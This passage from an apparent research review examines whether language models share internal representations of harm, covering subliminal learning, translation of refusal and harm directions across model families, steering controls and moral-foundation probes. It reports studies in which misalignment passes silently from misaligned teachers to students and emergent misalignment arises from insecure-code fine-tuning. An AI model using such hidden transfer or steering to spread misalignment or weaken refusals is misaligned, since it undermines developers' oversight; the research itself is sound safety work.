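The inherited change is visible in activations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the activations of 30 students had shifted along the direction that their teacher's system prompt (the standing instructions that gave it the trait) produces in the base model. The average cosine between the students' shifts and that direction was 0.63, and the students had moved 26% as far along it as the prompt moves the base model. The teachers' directions were very similar to each other, so part of that match may not be specific to the trait. After what related teachers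 had in common was subtracted, each student was still closest to its own teacher, with an average cosine of 0.31, compared with −0.15 for the others.

If unrelated models had the same internal links between numbers and owls, subliminal learning should work between them too. Later tests found that it sometimes does, but the effect is usually weak. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting after training on those answers. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

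Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the shared history step by step in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and control students on numbers from models without that preference. The table gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median rise among only those students.

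| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so a common origin isn't necessary. But the median rise between separate Pythia runs was less than one-fortieth of the median rise within one model, although the largest single rise between runs was 61 points.

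In the OLMo models, shared training data mattered more than shared starting weights. The median rise was 9.6 points within one model, 3.4 between models trained on the same text from different starting weights, and 2.1 between models trained on different text from the same starting weights. This gives some support to the idea that models trained on the same data can develop similar internal structure even if they start from different weights.

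It is less clear what that structure is. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences of numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. In Pythia, these sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer within a model. Part of the signal may therefore be an association between certain numbers and certain animals, which two models could learn from the same text.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which the teacher acts much like a random network when it writes the numbers. The link between a trait and the numbers would then be arbitrary, and only a student with the same starting weights could decode it. This fits the large advantage of shared weights, but Tang and colleagues found that Pythia models from early in pretraining could acquire a strong preference and yet passed on little of it through numbers. Transfer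 rose sharply later, so it seems to depend on something the models learn.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave the student more information about the teacher. The student wrote ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and teachers that shared the student's base model had no consistent advantage. However, those probabilities include the teacher's scores for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, removing the names sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a 410-million-parameter one. This kind of transfer needs little shared internal structure, because the student is trained directly on which words the teacher favours.

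*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that ordinary text can also carry traits across models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. Such text can contain many more meaningful hints about the trait than a list of numbers can.

Askin and colleagues used misaligned teachers to train students that started from the same aligned model. Misalignment transferred even when the students wrote their own answers to harmless prompts and the teacher only scored their tokens. The teacher determined which tasks and topics the misalignment affected most, and the training data determined how much of it transferred. These experiments all used a common base model, so they can't show whether an unrelated student would learn the same thing.

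These results are relevant when a company trains its model on another company's outputs. If the base models differ, the student model probably inherits little through hidden signals, but it can still learn a great deal about harm from the visible content, such as which requests the other company's model refuses and what reasons it gives.

### Runs that share only their data

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked how similar predictions were across Pythia runs that differed only in their random seed, with five seeds at each of five model sizes. At first, all the models gave every token about the same probability. Their predictions became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then less alike as they learned to use context. After about 2,000 training steps, the larger models slowly grew more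 similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions improved throughout, so models can get better at the same task while becoming less alike.

The runs agreed most about frequent tokens and grammatical words such as "the", and least about rare tokens and content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives). On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they had started. Bangachev and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency across unrelated models. Words for particular harms, such as "arson" and "embezzlement", are content words and often rare, so separate runs would probably differ most on them. However, the largest model in the seed comparison had only 410 million parameters, and agreement rose with size, so today's models would probably agree more.

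van der Wal and colleagues tested the representations of these models with probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. The probes reached similar scores across seeds and improved at similar stages of training. But the models agreed only moderately in their answers to multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Equal probe scores again show only sameness of readout. *Logic Before Language* (2026) has a similar limit. Three seeds produced nearly the same pattern of similarity between layers, but the comparison was within each model, so it would come out the same if their harm directions were completely different.

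Tang and colleagues found that the PolyPythias models released as having different starting weights did not use different seeds for those weights. Any agreement among these models would therefore not show whether models converge from different starting weights. Tang and colleagues had to retrain two models to separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order.

Separately trained models share few individual neurons. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts across GPT-2 models with different random starts. Neurons are a poor unit for comparison because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Studies that used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, found much more similarity across models. Two models could well have the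 same harm direction, then, even if they share no neuron for harm.

Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data also agree less on which requests they refuse (a correlation of 0.81) than models that share a run (0.98), according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026).

Whole-space similarity scores are a poor way to tell inheritance from convergence. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on tracing models' origins, reports high CKA between unrelated models, even after correcting for width bias. With untrained networks, the scores for most pairs fell to between 0.31 and 0.54. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, but they did not correct their scores for width bias. The two studies also used different questions, so the correction may not explain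 the whole difference. Still, the corrected scores suggest that training makes unrelated models more alike.

None of these comparisons across seeds looked for a harm direction. A direct test would be to find a harm direction in each of several separate training runs, translate the directions between runs with a map fitted on neutral text, and compare how well they match with how well the directions match between fine-tunes of a single run. The billion-parameter OLMo models that Tang and colleagues used would suit this test because they include pairs that differ in starting weights, in training text, or in both.

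## Translating a harm direction from one model into another

To translate a harm direction between model families, researchers find the direction in a source model, fit a map from the source's activations to the target's, and apply the map to the direction. They then check whether the mapped direction detects harm or changes behaviour in the target. This procedure tests the two stronger senses of sameness, translation and causal role.

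### Why raw coordinates fail

If two models have equal width, a researcher can add one model's vector to the other's activations without a map. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tried this with LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked words, and Llama-3-8B, which writes one token at a time. The vector that best controlled refusals in LLaDA had no effect in Llama. This test can't support the paper's conclusion that the direction is specific to diffusion models, because raw directions can differ even when two models represent harm identically. In the quarter-turn example, they were at right angles. Two ordinary models with different starting weights would probably fail the same test.

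Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tried the same thing between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using seven concepts such as sycophancy and survival instinct. They also tried translating the vectors with a matrix of random numbers. Each test question had two answers, and under both kinds of steering the models mostly ended up near 50%, as they would by guessing.

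### A worked translation

Suppose models A and B have activations of two numbers each, and we give both models four neutral prompts. The table shows each model's activations minus that model's average.

| Neutral prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Mend a bicycle | (0, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Describe a sunset | (−2, 0) | (−2, −2) |
| Add up a bill | (0, −2) | (2, −1) |

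We want the rotation that brings A's points as close as possible to B's. For each prompt, at (a₁, a₂) in A and (b₁, b₂) in B, we calculate a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, then sum each over the four prompts to get 12 and 16. Dividing both by √(12² + 16²) = 20 gives the cosine and sine of the best angle, 0.6 and 0.8, so the angle is 53°. The rotation sends (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). The rotated points don't match B's exactly, because B's are further from the centre.

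Model A's harm direction is (0.6, 0.8), as before, and the rotation maps it to (−0.28, 0.96). We can check this against B's own harm direction, which is (0, 1) if B's harmful requests average (1, 3) and its harmless ones average (1, −2). The cosine between the mapped direction and B's own is 0.96, an angle of 16°.

In two dimensions, a random direction would come within 16° of the correct direction about one time in eleven. In thousands of dimensions, it would almost never come that close, so a match within 16° would be very strong evidence.

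### Three ways to fit the map

The rotation is an example of the orthogonal method, also called Procrustes. For real models, put the centred activations in matrices X and Y, with one column per prompt, and take the singular value decomposition

YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, then W = UVᵀ

The map W can rotate and reflect the space but not stretch it. There is also a version for models of different widths.

Ridge regression allows stretching. It looks for the matrix W that minimises

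‖WX − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term penalises large entries. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. In the example, least squares gives the map from (x, y) to (x − y, x + 0.5y), which matches all four prompts exactly. It carries the harm direction to (−0.2, 1), which is 11° from B's own.

The penalty shrinks the map most in directions where A's neutral activations vary least. Along a principal axis of the data, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares map by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the squares of A's neutral activations along that axis. Here s is 8 in every direction, so with λ = 1 the map shrinks evenly by a ninth. But if the neutral prompts hardly varied along the harm direction, with s = 0.1, the translated direction would keep only an eleventh of its length, so a map fitted on neutral text can lose a concept that both models have.

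The anchor-based method fits no matrix. It describes a direction v in model A by its cosine with each anchor prompt's activation, which produces a list of numbers that can be called a fingerprint. In the example, the fingerprint of A's harm direction is (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8). To get a direction in B, scale each of B's anchor activations to length 1, multiply it by the matching number in the fingerprint, and add the results:

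v_B = f₁z₁ + f₂z₂ + … + f_N z_N

The translated direction is 20° from B's own harm direction. Fingerprints can also be compared directly, because they have one number per anchor whatever the model's width. The fingerprints of the two models' harm directions have a cosine of 0.93.

### Maps fitted on the concept itself

Huang and colleagues used least squares to fit a map that translates vectors between Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. For harmfulness, they measured how often the steered model's output was harmful. They fitted the map either on the same contrasting texts that defined the harmfulness vector or on texts for another concept. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs. Where there are two source models, it gives a figure for each.

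| Target | No steering | Own vector | Carried, map fitted on harm texts | Carried, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 96, 96 | 94, 36 |
| Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 90, 88 | 42, 32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 96, 98 | 38, 64 |

The method could produce the apparent near-perfect transfer in the fourth column even between models that have no representations in common. If there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation, least squares can usually find a map that matches the activations for every text exactly. The map then also matches their averages, so it turns the source's difference between harmful and harmless text into the target's own difference. The match was also close for other concepts, such as survival instinct, where Llama 2's own vector raised the probability of the relevant answer to 60.00% and the two vectors carried over to it raised it to 59.95%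 and 59.97%.

The last column is the better test, because the map could not simply copy the target's harmfulness vector. Steering still worked in all six cases, but the average fell to 51%. In Llama 2, the vector from Llama 3.1 did much worse than the one from Qwen2 (36% against 94%), so sharing a developer did not help here.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that classifiers largely keep their accuracy when a linear map connects independently trained models. But the maps were fitted with supervision from the task, so they could have learned the distinction the classifiers needed.

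Translation can also work for concepts besides harm. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original. A probe trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter one as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Vectors that change the language of a reply transferred well between two Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others. The models in each pair came from the same family, so these results are a rough upper limit on what to expect between unrelated models.

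In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used learned mappings to transfer vectors between models for two safety tasks: refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). They report that the transferred vectors changed output predictably in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Both tasks concern what a model does, so these results don't show whether the models recognise harm in the same way.

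### Five families and 300 anchors

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, applied the anchor method to five models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model 300 anchor prompts and recorded the activation at the last token. For each of ten contrasts, they used 100 pairs of prompts to find a direction in each model, then compared the directions' fingerprints across models.

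To test detection, they trained a classifier on the fingerprints of prompts in four models and tested it on new prompts in the fifth. They used the fifth model's activations for the anchors but no labelled examples from it. The table shows some of the contrasts. The cosine columns are averages over pairs of models, and the AUROC columns show how well the classifier worked in the held-out model.

| Contrast | Cosine, four families without Gemma | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC, four families | AUROC, Gemma |
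|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign requests | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Toxic comments and news | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Positive and negative sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Anger and joy | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| All ten contrasts | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Kim and Han call the contrast in the top row "refusal", but they define it by the requests rather than the model's replies. Both kinds of request come from one dataset, WildJailbreak, so the result is more informative than the perfect score on toxicity. The toxicity contrast compares online comments with news reports, which a model could separate by topic or style alone.

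On two other test sets, the request classifier's AUROC averaged 0.96 (XSTest) and 0.81 (JailbreakBench) across the four families. JailbreakBench is harder partly because some of its "benign" requests are borderline, such as a request for a story whose main character uses heroin.

The anchors were not neutral, however, because 40 of the 300 came from toxicity datasets and 80 from safety datasets, including HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest itself. Kim and Han checked that no anchor also appeared in the test data, and they gave the method no labels for the anchors. Even so, each fingerprint includes a prompt's similarity to the 80 safety prompts, and a classifier could rely on those numbers alone. The study therefore shows that different models similarly represent which requests resemble known harmful ones, but not that neutral text is enough to transfer the concept between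 models.

The cosines also need a baseline, because two fingerprints can be similar even when their directions represent different concepts. If the anchors differ mostly in whether they are mathematics problems, nearly every direction's fingerprint will have one sign on the mathematics anchors and the opposite sign on the rest, and any two fingerprints will have a cosine close to 1 or −1. The average cosine for mismatched concepts, such as Llama's harm direction and Qwen's sentiment direction, would be a useful baseline, but Kim and Han don't report it. Their plot does group the fingerprints by concept more than by model, at least outside Gemma, so this effect probably doesn't explain all of the agreement.

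Layer choice inflates the cosines further, because Kim and Han tried seven depths in each model and kept the layer that maximised the similarity between families, which is the quantity they report. This affects the 0.79 cosine more than the detection results, since using the layer five-eighths of the way through every model gave almost the same AUROC as the selected layers.

They also steered Mistral with a direction built from the other four models. Moving from a strong push against the direction to a strong push along it raised the share of safe replies by 22 percentage points on WildJailbreak, 43 on JailbreakBench and 46 on XSTest. Mistral's own direction raised it by 31, 44 and 55 points, while a random vector raised it by only 3, 7 and 2. This is some of the best evidence for a shared causal role, although the anchors again included safety prompts.

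### The trouble with Gemma

Gemma was the exception throughout Kim and Han's study, and other researchers have had trouble with it too. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Pairs that included Gemma consistently matched less well, and their layers corresponded less clearly.

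Gemma still seems to represent harm, since Llorente-Saguer's probes detected it in Gemma-3 about as well as in the other families. When Kim and Han used Gemma as the only source for a classifier in Mistral, its AUROC averaged 0.92 over the ten contrasts, compared with 0.74 for classifiers carried into Gemma. Transfer into Gemma may be worse because a few very large values dominate its activations. Such values can distort cosines, as Tsatsos found in other models, and a fingerprint consists entirely of cosines.

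Sudakov and colleagues also question the usual practice of matching each layer with just one other. Their method predicts each layer of the target model from all the source model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. When they restricted it to one source layer, it did worse on every measure of how well it retrieved the right activation. A harm direction that fails to transfer between two chosen layers may therefore still have a counterpart spread over several. But success with such a flexible map would be weaker evidence of a shared direction, because the map itself could account for more of the match.

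The informal test that found weak CKA between families also included transferring a toxicity probe between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Using a map fitted on 10,000 general web texts, the transferred probe had an accuracy of only 0.636, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The same procedure between two Llama models gave 0.739. Between Gemma and Qwen, a sentiment probe did not transfer at all, while a probe for sports news reached 0.713.

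These figures are evidence against the idea that any concept transfers easily between small models, but they come from only one pair, which includes Gemma. A map fitted on the toxicity data itself did even worse, at 0.589. Since that map had the most relevant data, the difficulty may have been in fitting the map rather than in the concept. A full map between activations of 2,304 and 1,536 numbers has about 3.5 million entries to estimate.

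### From language models to image generators

Poppi and colleagues come closest to the ideal test in their image experiments, because they fitted the map only on benign text, using 27,000 passages and image captions. They took safety directions from Llama, Mistral and Qwen language models and translated them into the text encoders that turn a prompt into activations for an image generator. In the two Flux generators, the encoder was T5, an older Google model with a different architecture from any of the source models.

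A map fitted on benign text can stretch or shrink a safety direction by an arbitrary amount, so only the mapped vector's orientation was kept. Its length was set to the source vector's length multiplied by the ratio of typical activation sizes in the two models. Without this rescaling, steering worked less well and less consistently.

The table shows the percentage of generated images that detectors flagged as unsafe, on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts. The carried directions came from Llama-3.1-8B.

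| Generator | No steering | Own direction | Carried by ridge regression | Carried by orthogonal map | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 28.1 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 3.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 8.7 | 22.2 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 17.1 |

The harm direction translated with ridge regression worked nearly as well as the generator's own, and better than a random vector in all four generators. In Flux, the random vector had almost no effect, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result.

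In Qwen-Image and Z-Image, however, the random vector removed more than two-fifths of the unsafe images, so only part of the effect in those models is specific to the translated direction. The orthogonal map lowered the rate of unsafe images even further, but it also degraded image quality. In Z-Image, it raised a standard measure of how far images depart from a reference set (lower is better) from 31.7 to 73.5, compared with 42.2 for ridge regression and 45.8 for the random vector. This damage may explain part of the lower rate, because violence is harder to recognise in damaged images.

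It is also unclear how abstract the carried concept is. One of the pairs used to find it contrasts a man lying still on a pavement with a bloodied corpse in the same place. The direction could make images safer by representing only blood and nudity, not harm. Poppi and colleagues also tried steering with the target encoder's own activation for a string of category names such as "violence". This roughly halved unsafe images in Flux1-Schnell but had little effect in Z-Image and none in Qwen-Image. So the carried direction contains information that the category names don't, though it may still concern visible content more than wrongdoing.

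### When a random vector works as well

The most thorough test of specificity is in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned four small models, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, on the same insecure code. As expected from emergent misalignment, this also changed the models' behaviour on unrelated prompts. Syed measured the change by "code spillover", the number of replies to 115 prompts that contained unrequested code or references to insecure code. It rose from 4 replies in each original model to between 43 and 76 after fine-tuning.

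For each of four models, Syed computed a direction as the average activations after fine-tuning minus the average before. Subtracting this direction should move the model back towards its original behaviour. Syed also used ridge regression to translate each direction into the other three models, and subtracted it there.

Every successful intervention was then compared with three controls of equal length: a random vector, a vector at right angles to the real one, and a direction from the wrong layer or source model. An intervention counted as specific only if every control had less than half its effect.

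| Direction from → into | Spillover before | After | Controls with at least half the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 70 | 32 | None |
| Llama → Llama | 83 | 32 | None |
| Ministral → Ministral | 55 | 17 | None |
| Gemma → Gemma | 49 | 28 | Random, in one of four draws |
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 | 27 | Random, wrong layer or source |
| Qwen → Llama | 79 | 33 | All three |
| Gemma → Llama | 79 | 56 | All three |
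| Qwen → Ministral | 55 | 30 | Random, right-angled |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 | 35 | All three |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 | 69 | All three |

Six of the twelve translated directions reduced spillover, by 13 to 46 replies out of 115. These effects are large, but they are not strong evidence that the families share a direction for misalignment, because a random vector had at least half the effect in all six cases and a right-angled one did in five. Within a single model, the true direction clearly outperformed its controls in three of the four families and mostly did in Gemma.

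Syed concludes that directions carried over from another model influence behaviour without targeting misalignment, and suggests that the target models are just sensitive to being pushed. A fall in bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence by itself that a direction targets misalignment, because any push that stops a model from inserting code counts as a success, even if it works by disrupting whatever the model was doing.

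The published figures suggest a more specific explanation: the carried vectors were too long. In Llama, random vectors matched to the model's own direction changed at most two replies. Random vectors matched to the direction carried from Qwen must have changed at least 23, because they had at least half that direction's effect. Both tests used the same model and the same kind of control, so the most likely difference is the length of the vectors.

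The size of the shift that fine-tuning caused in each model could also explain which transfers worked. Measured in standard deviations of each model's normal activations, Syed reports shifts of 614 in Gemma, 96 in Qwen, 24 in Ministral and 19 in Llama. All six transfers from a model with a larger shift to one with a smaller shift worked, while the six reverse transfers failed, changing at most one reply. Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as good "donors" of directions and Llama as a good receiver. But a linear map tends to turn a shift that is very large relative to the source's normal spread into one that is very large relative to the target's, which would produce the same ranking even if the directions had nothing in common.

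If that is right, the failed controls don't prove that the models lack a shared direction, because at such lengths even a perfectly translated vector might look no better than a random one. A fairer test would be to shorten every translated vector to the length of the target's own direction and repeat the controls. Until someone does this, Syed's experiment provides no good evidence of specific transfer in any of the twelve model pairs.

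Carried directions may have worked better for detection than for steering. In most pairs, they separated the fine-tuned target's activations from the original's with 72–93% accuracy. Syed ran no random-direction control for this, but we can roughly estimate how one would perform by assuming that activations spread equally in every direction. Qwen has 1,536 dimensions, so a typical random direction would capture about 1/√1536 of the shift of 96 standard deviations, or 2.4 standard deviations. That would give 89% accuracy if the direction's sign were right, so the 75–85% for directions carried into Qwen is unimpressive. In Llama, the same calculation gives only 58%, compared with 77–92% for the carried directions. Some information may therefore have survived translation into Llama, even though steering with the carried directions was not specific.

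Other limitations make it risky to generalise too far from this study. The models had only one to three billion parameters and received only one kind of harmful training. Code in a reply is a narrow sign of misalignment and may be more a malfunction than a harm. The directions separate a fine-tuned model from its original rather than harmful text from harmless text, so they may include changes unrelated to misalignment.

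Syed trained another Qwen model on secure code and found a shift of exactly zero, which would suggest that the shift depends on the insecure content. But any fine-tuning should move activations a little, so an exact zero is surprising and the control is worth repeating.

The maps were also poor compared with those in other studies. Syed fitted them on the same 115 prompts used for testing, while Poppi and colleagues used 27,000 texts. A map fitted on 115 prompts can transfer only the part of a direction that lies within the span of those prompts' activations.

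### What counts as a good control

Random vectors can also change a model's behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tested directions that switch a model's replies between Chinese and English. The real directions always worked better, but random vectors of equal length also pushed some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. The paper recommends judging a direction against each model's background sensitivity to random vectors rather than assuming they have no effect. Mistral showed such sensitivity in Kim and Han's experiments. Strong steering reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems from 64% to 15% or less, whether they used the direction carried over from another model, Mistral's own or a random one.

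The studies of harm and safety differ in how well they controlled for this.

| Study | Map or anchors based on | Controls for the harm or safety direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Texts for harm or another concept | Random and missing maps, but not for harmfulness | Unknown for harmfulness |
| Kim and Han | 300 anchors, 120 of them on toxicity or safety | Random vector, in Mistral | Carried direction much better |
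| Poppi and colleagues | Benign text only | Random vector and category names, in four generators | Carried direction better, by a varying margin |
| Syed | The 115 test prompts | Random, right-angled, and wrong layer or source | Carried directions not specific |

Syed's negative result deserves more weight than the positive ones because its controls were stricter and it shows how large a nonspecific effect can be. But it doesn't invalidate the positive results. In Flux and Mistral, random vectors had almost no effect while transferred directions worked well, and Syed's explanation can't account for that.

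However, a random vector is a fairly weak control. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a random vector in 4,096 dimensions lies largely outside them, so it may have little effect on later layers. A carried direction is built from real activations, so it may have more effect simply because it lies along directions the model uses. A stricter control would be a random mixture of neutral activations, or a carried direction for an unrelated concept, with the same length.

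Both positive studies also transferred directions for other concepts, which could serve as controls. Kim and Han transferred directions for sentiment and emotion into Mistral and could measure whether these also change its refusals. Poppi and colleagues transferred directions that remove particular celebrities and brands from images. If the direction for removing Adidas shoes reduced violent images as much as the safety direction did, the generators' safer output would not be evidence of a shared concept of harm.

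## How finer moral concepts are arranged, and which belong to one model only

The translation studies mostly simplified harm to a single direction. Murder, betraying a friend and desecrating a grave are all wrongs, but a model could represent them quite differently. If harm is several concepts, researchers can compare how different models arrange them and look for any that only one model has.

### One kind of wrong or six

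Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment rests on one concern or several. In the theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act when they see one party harming another, so harm underlies every moral judgment. Moral Foundations Theory instead proposes several separate concerns, each with an opposite: care/cruelty, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. Some versions add liberty/oppression. In this theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while the other three bind communities together.

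A model's directions for the six foundations would nearly coincide if it represented every wrong as harm, and would be at right angles if the foundations had nothing in common. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson measured the angles in three OLMo models. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish 32 sentences about that foundation from 32 neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The table gives the cosines between the probe directions at layer 7 of the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters and 16 layers.

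| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average cosine between pairs of the six directions is 0.26, an angle of about 75°, so they are mostly distinct but share a small common component. Their average, which is roughly what a single "wrongness" direction would be, is about 52° from each.

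The lean could have come from the method, since any emotionally loaded text differs from neutral text in similar ways. To check, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for concepts such as sentiment, tense and grammaticality, and their average cosine was only 0.013. This control is useful but fairly weak, because tense and grammaticality have little to do with each other, whereas all six foundations concern people behaving badly. Directions for six kinds of bad news would be a stricter comparison. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common part may be emotional charge rather than morality.

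The moral probes seem to detect something the model learned, since their accuracy rose from 0.51 (chance) with random starting weights to 0.97 by step 5,000 of training. Maruyama and Pace's harm probes, by contrast, already did well on nearly random weights. Even so, the moral probes were nearly perfect from the first layer of the trained model, before much computation had taken place, so they may need only the meanings of individual words.

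The six directions fit dilemmas less well. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller (care against authority). On average, only 12% of a dilemma's direction, measured by squared length, lay in the plane spanned by the directions of its two foundations, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Much of the rest may reflect the style of the dilemmas, which read more like stories than the single-foundation sentences do.

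### Comparing angles without a map

Angles between directions in one model can be compared with those in another without translating between the models. In the earlier quarter-turn example, the first model's harm direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the second's was (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose the first model's direction for unfairness is (0, 1), which the quarter turn takes to (−1, 0). The coordinates differ, but the cosine between harm and unfairness is 0.8 in both models. Comparing these angles is representational similarity analysis applied to concepts instead of prompts. Six foundations give 15 pairwise cosines in a model of any width.

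Stretching does change the angles. If a third model doubles the first number of every activation, the differences between averages become (1.2, 0.8) and (0, 1), and their cosine falls to 0.55, but a linear map would still translate both directions exactly. So different angles, like different distances, don't rule out translation.

The three OLMo models had similar average cosines: 0.22–0.27 across the layers of the smallest, 0.19–0.24 in a seven-billion-parameter model, and 0.22–0.29 in a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its weights for each token). But models with similar averages can have completely different individual cosines. All three models also come from one developer.

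In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues compared seven base models from different developers (the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families), with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. They used about 200 short scenarios to compute a direction for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty, by subtracting the average activation on breaches of social convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

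In every base model, all five directions separated the labelled posts from posts about social conventions, but only weakly. Even at the best layer for each foundation, the average AUROC in the strongest model was 0.66, and the median for loyalty, the weakest foundation, was 0.56. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models encode moral concepts much as people judge them. That conclusion seems too strong for scores so close to guessing. In the smaller Llama base model, a third of the layers ranked the posts in the wrong order, compared with 4% after instruction training.

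Yu and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of foundations by how far apart their posts fell along a direction that separates the two, in units of the posts' spread. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, at distances between 0.06 and 0.27. Sanctity was far from the others in 12 of them. In the smaller instruction-tuned Llama, for example, authority was 0.82 from sanctity and only 0.07 from loyalty. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in every model except two versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

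Moral Foundations Theory predicts that loyalty and authority will be close together, but it also places sanctity near them and fairness near care. The models thus resemble each other more than they resemble the theory. Surveys of people in different cultures don't consistently produce the theory's two groups either, so the mismatch isn't necessarily a fault in the models.

The OLMo table shows some of the same pattern. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair, fairness is slightly closer to authority than to care, and among the five foundations that both studies cover, care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the rest. The two studies used different models, texts and measures, so this overlap is modest evidence for a common arrangement. But the differences in the table are small and come from one layer. Across all of the model's layers, the most consistent grouping was care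 with sanctity, a pair that Yu and colleagues found far apart in most of their models.

The 14 models are also not fully independent, since they come from seven pretraining runs by three developers. They were also all given the same posts. If posts about loyalty and authority discuss similar subjects, any model would place the two concepts close together, and a simple word count might too. Running the same analysis on untrained networks would show how much of the arrangement comes from the posts.

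Directions for the same foundation may not match within a single model. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in the larger dense OLMo model from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and tested on people. Each new direction was between 78° and 86° from the one computed from the original sentences. Much of that gap probably comes from having only five vignettes per foundation, but the choice of examples still seems to matter, as the choice of layer and tokens does.

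Instruction training also affected the families differently. It made care much easier to separate in the smaller Llama and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in the smallest Qwen. This fits the prediction that developers' own training makes models less alike, although these measurements do not identify which part of the training was responsible.

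### Weights shared across kinds of harm

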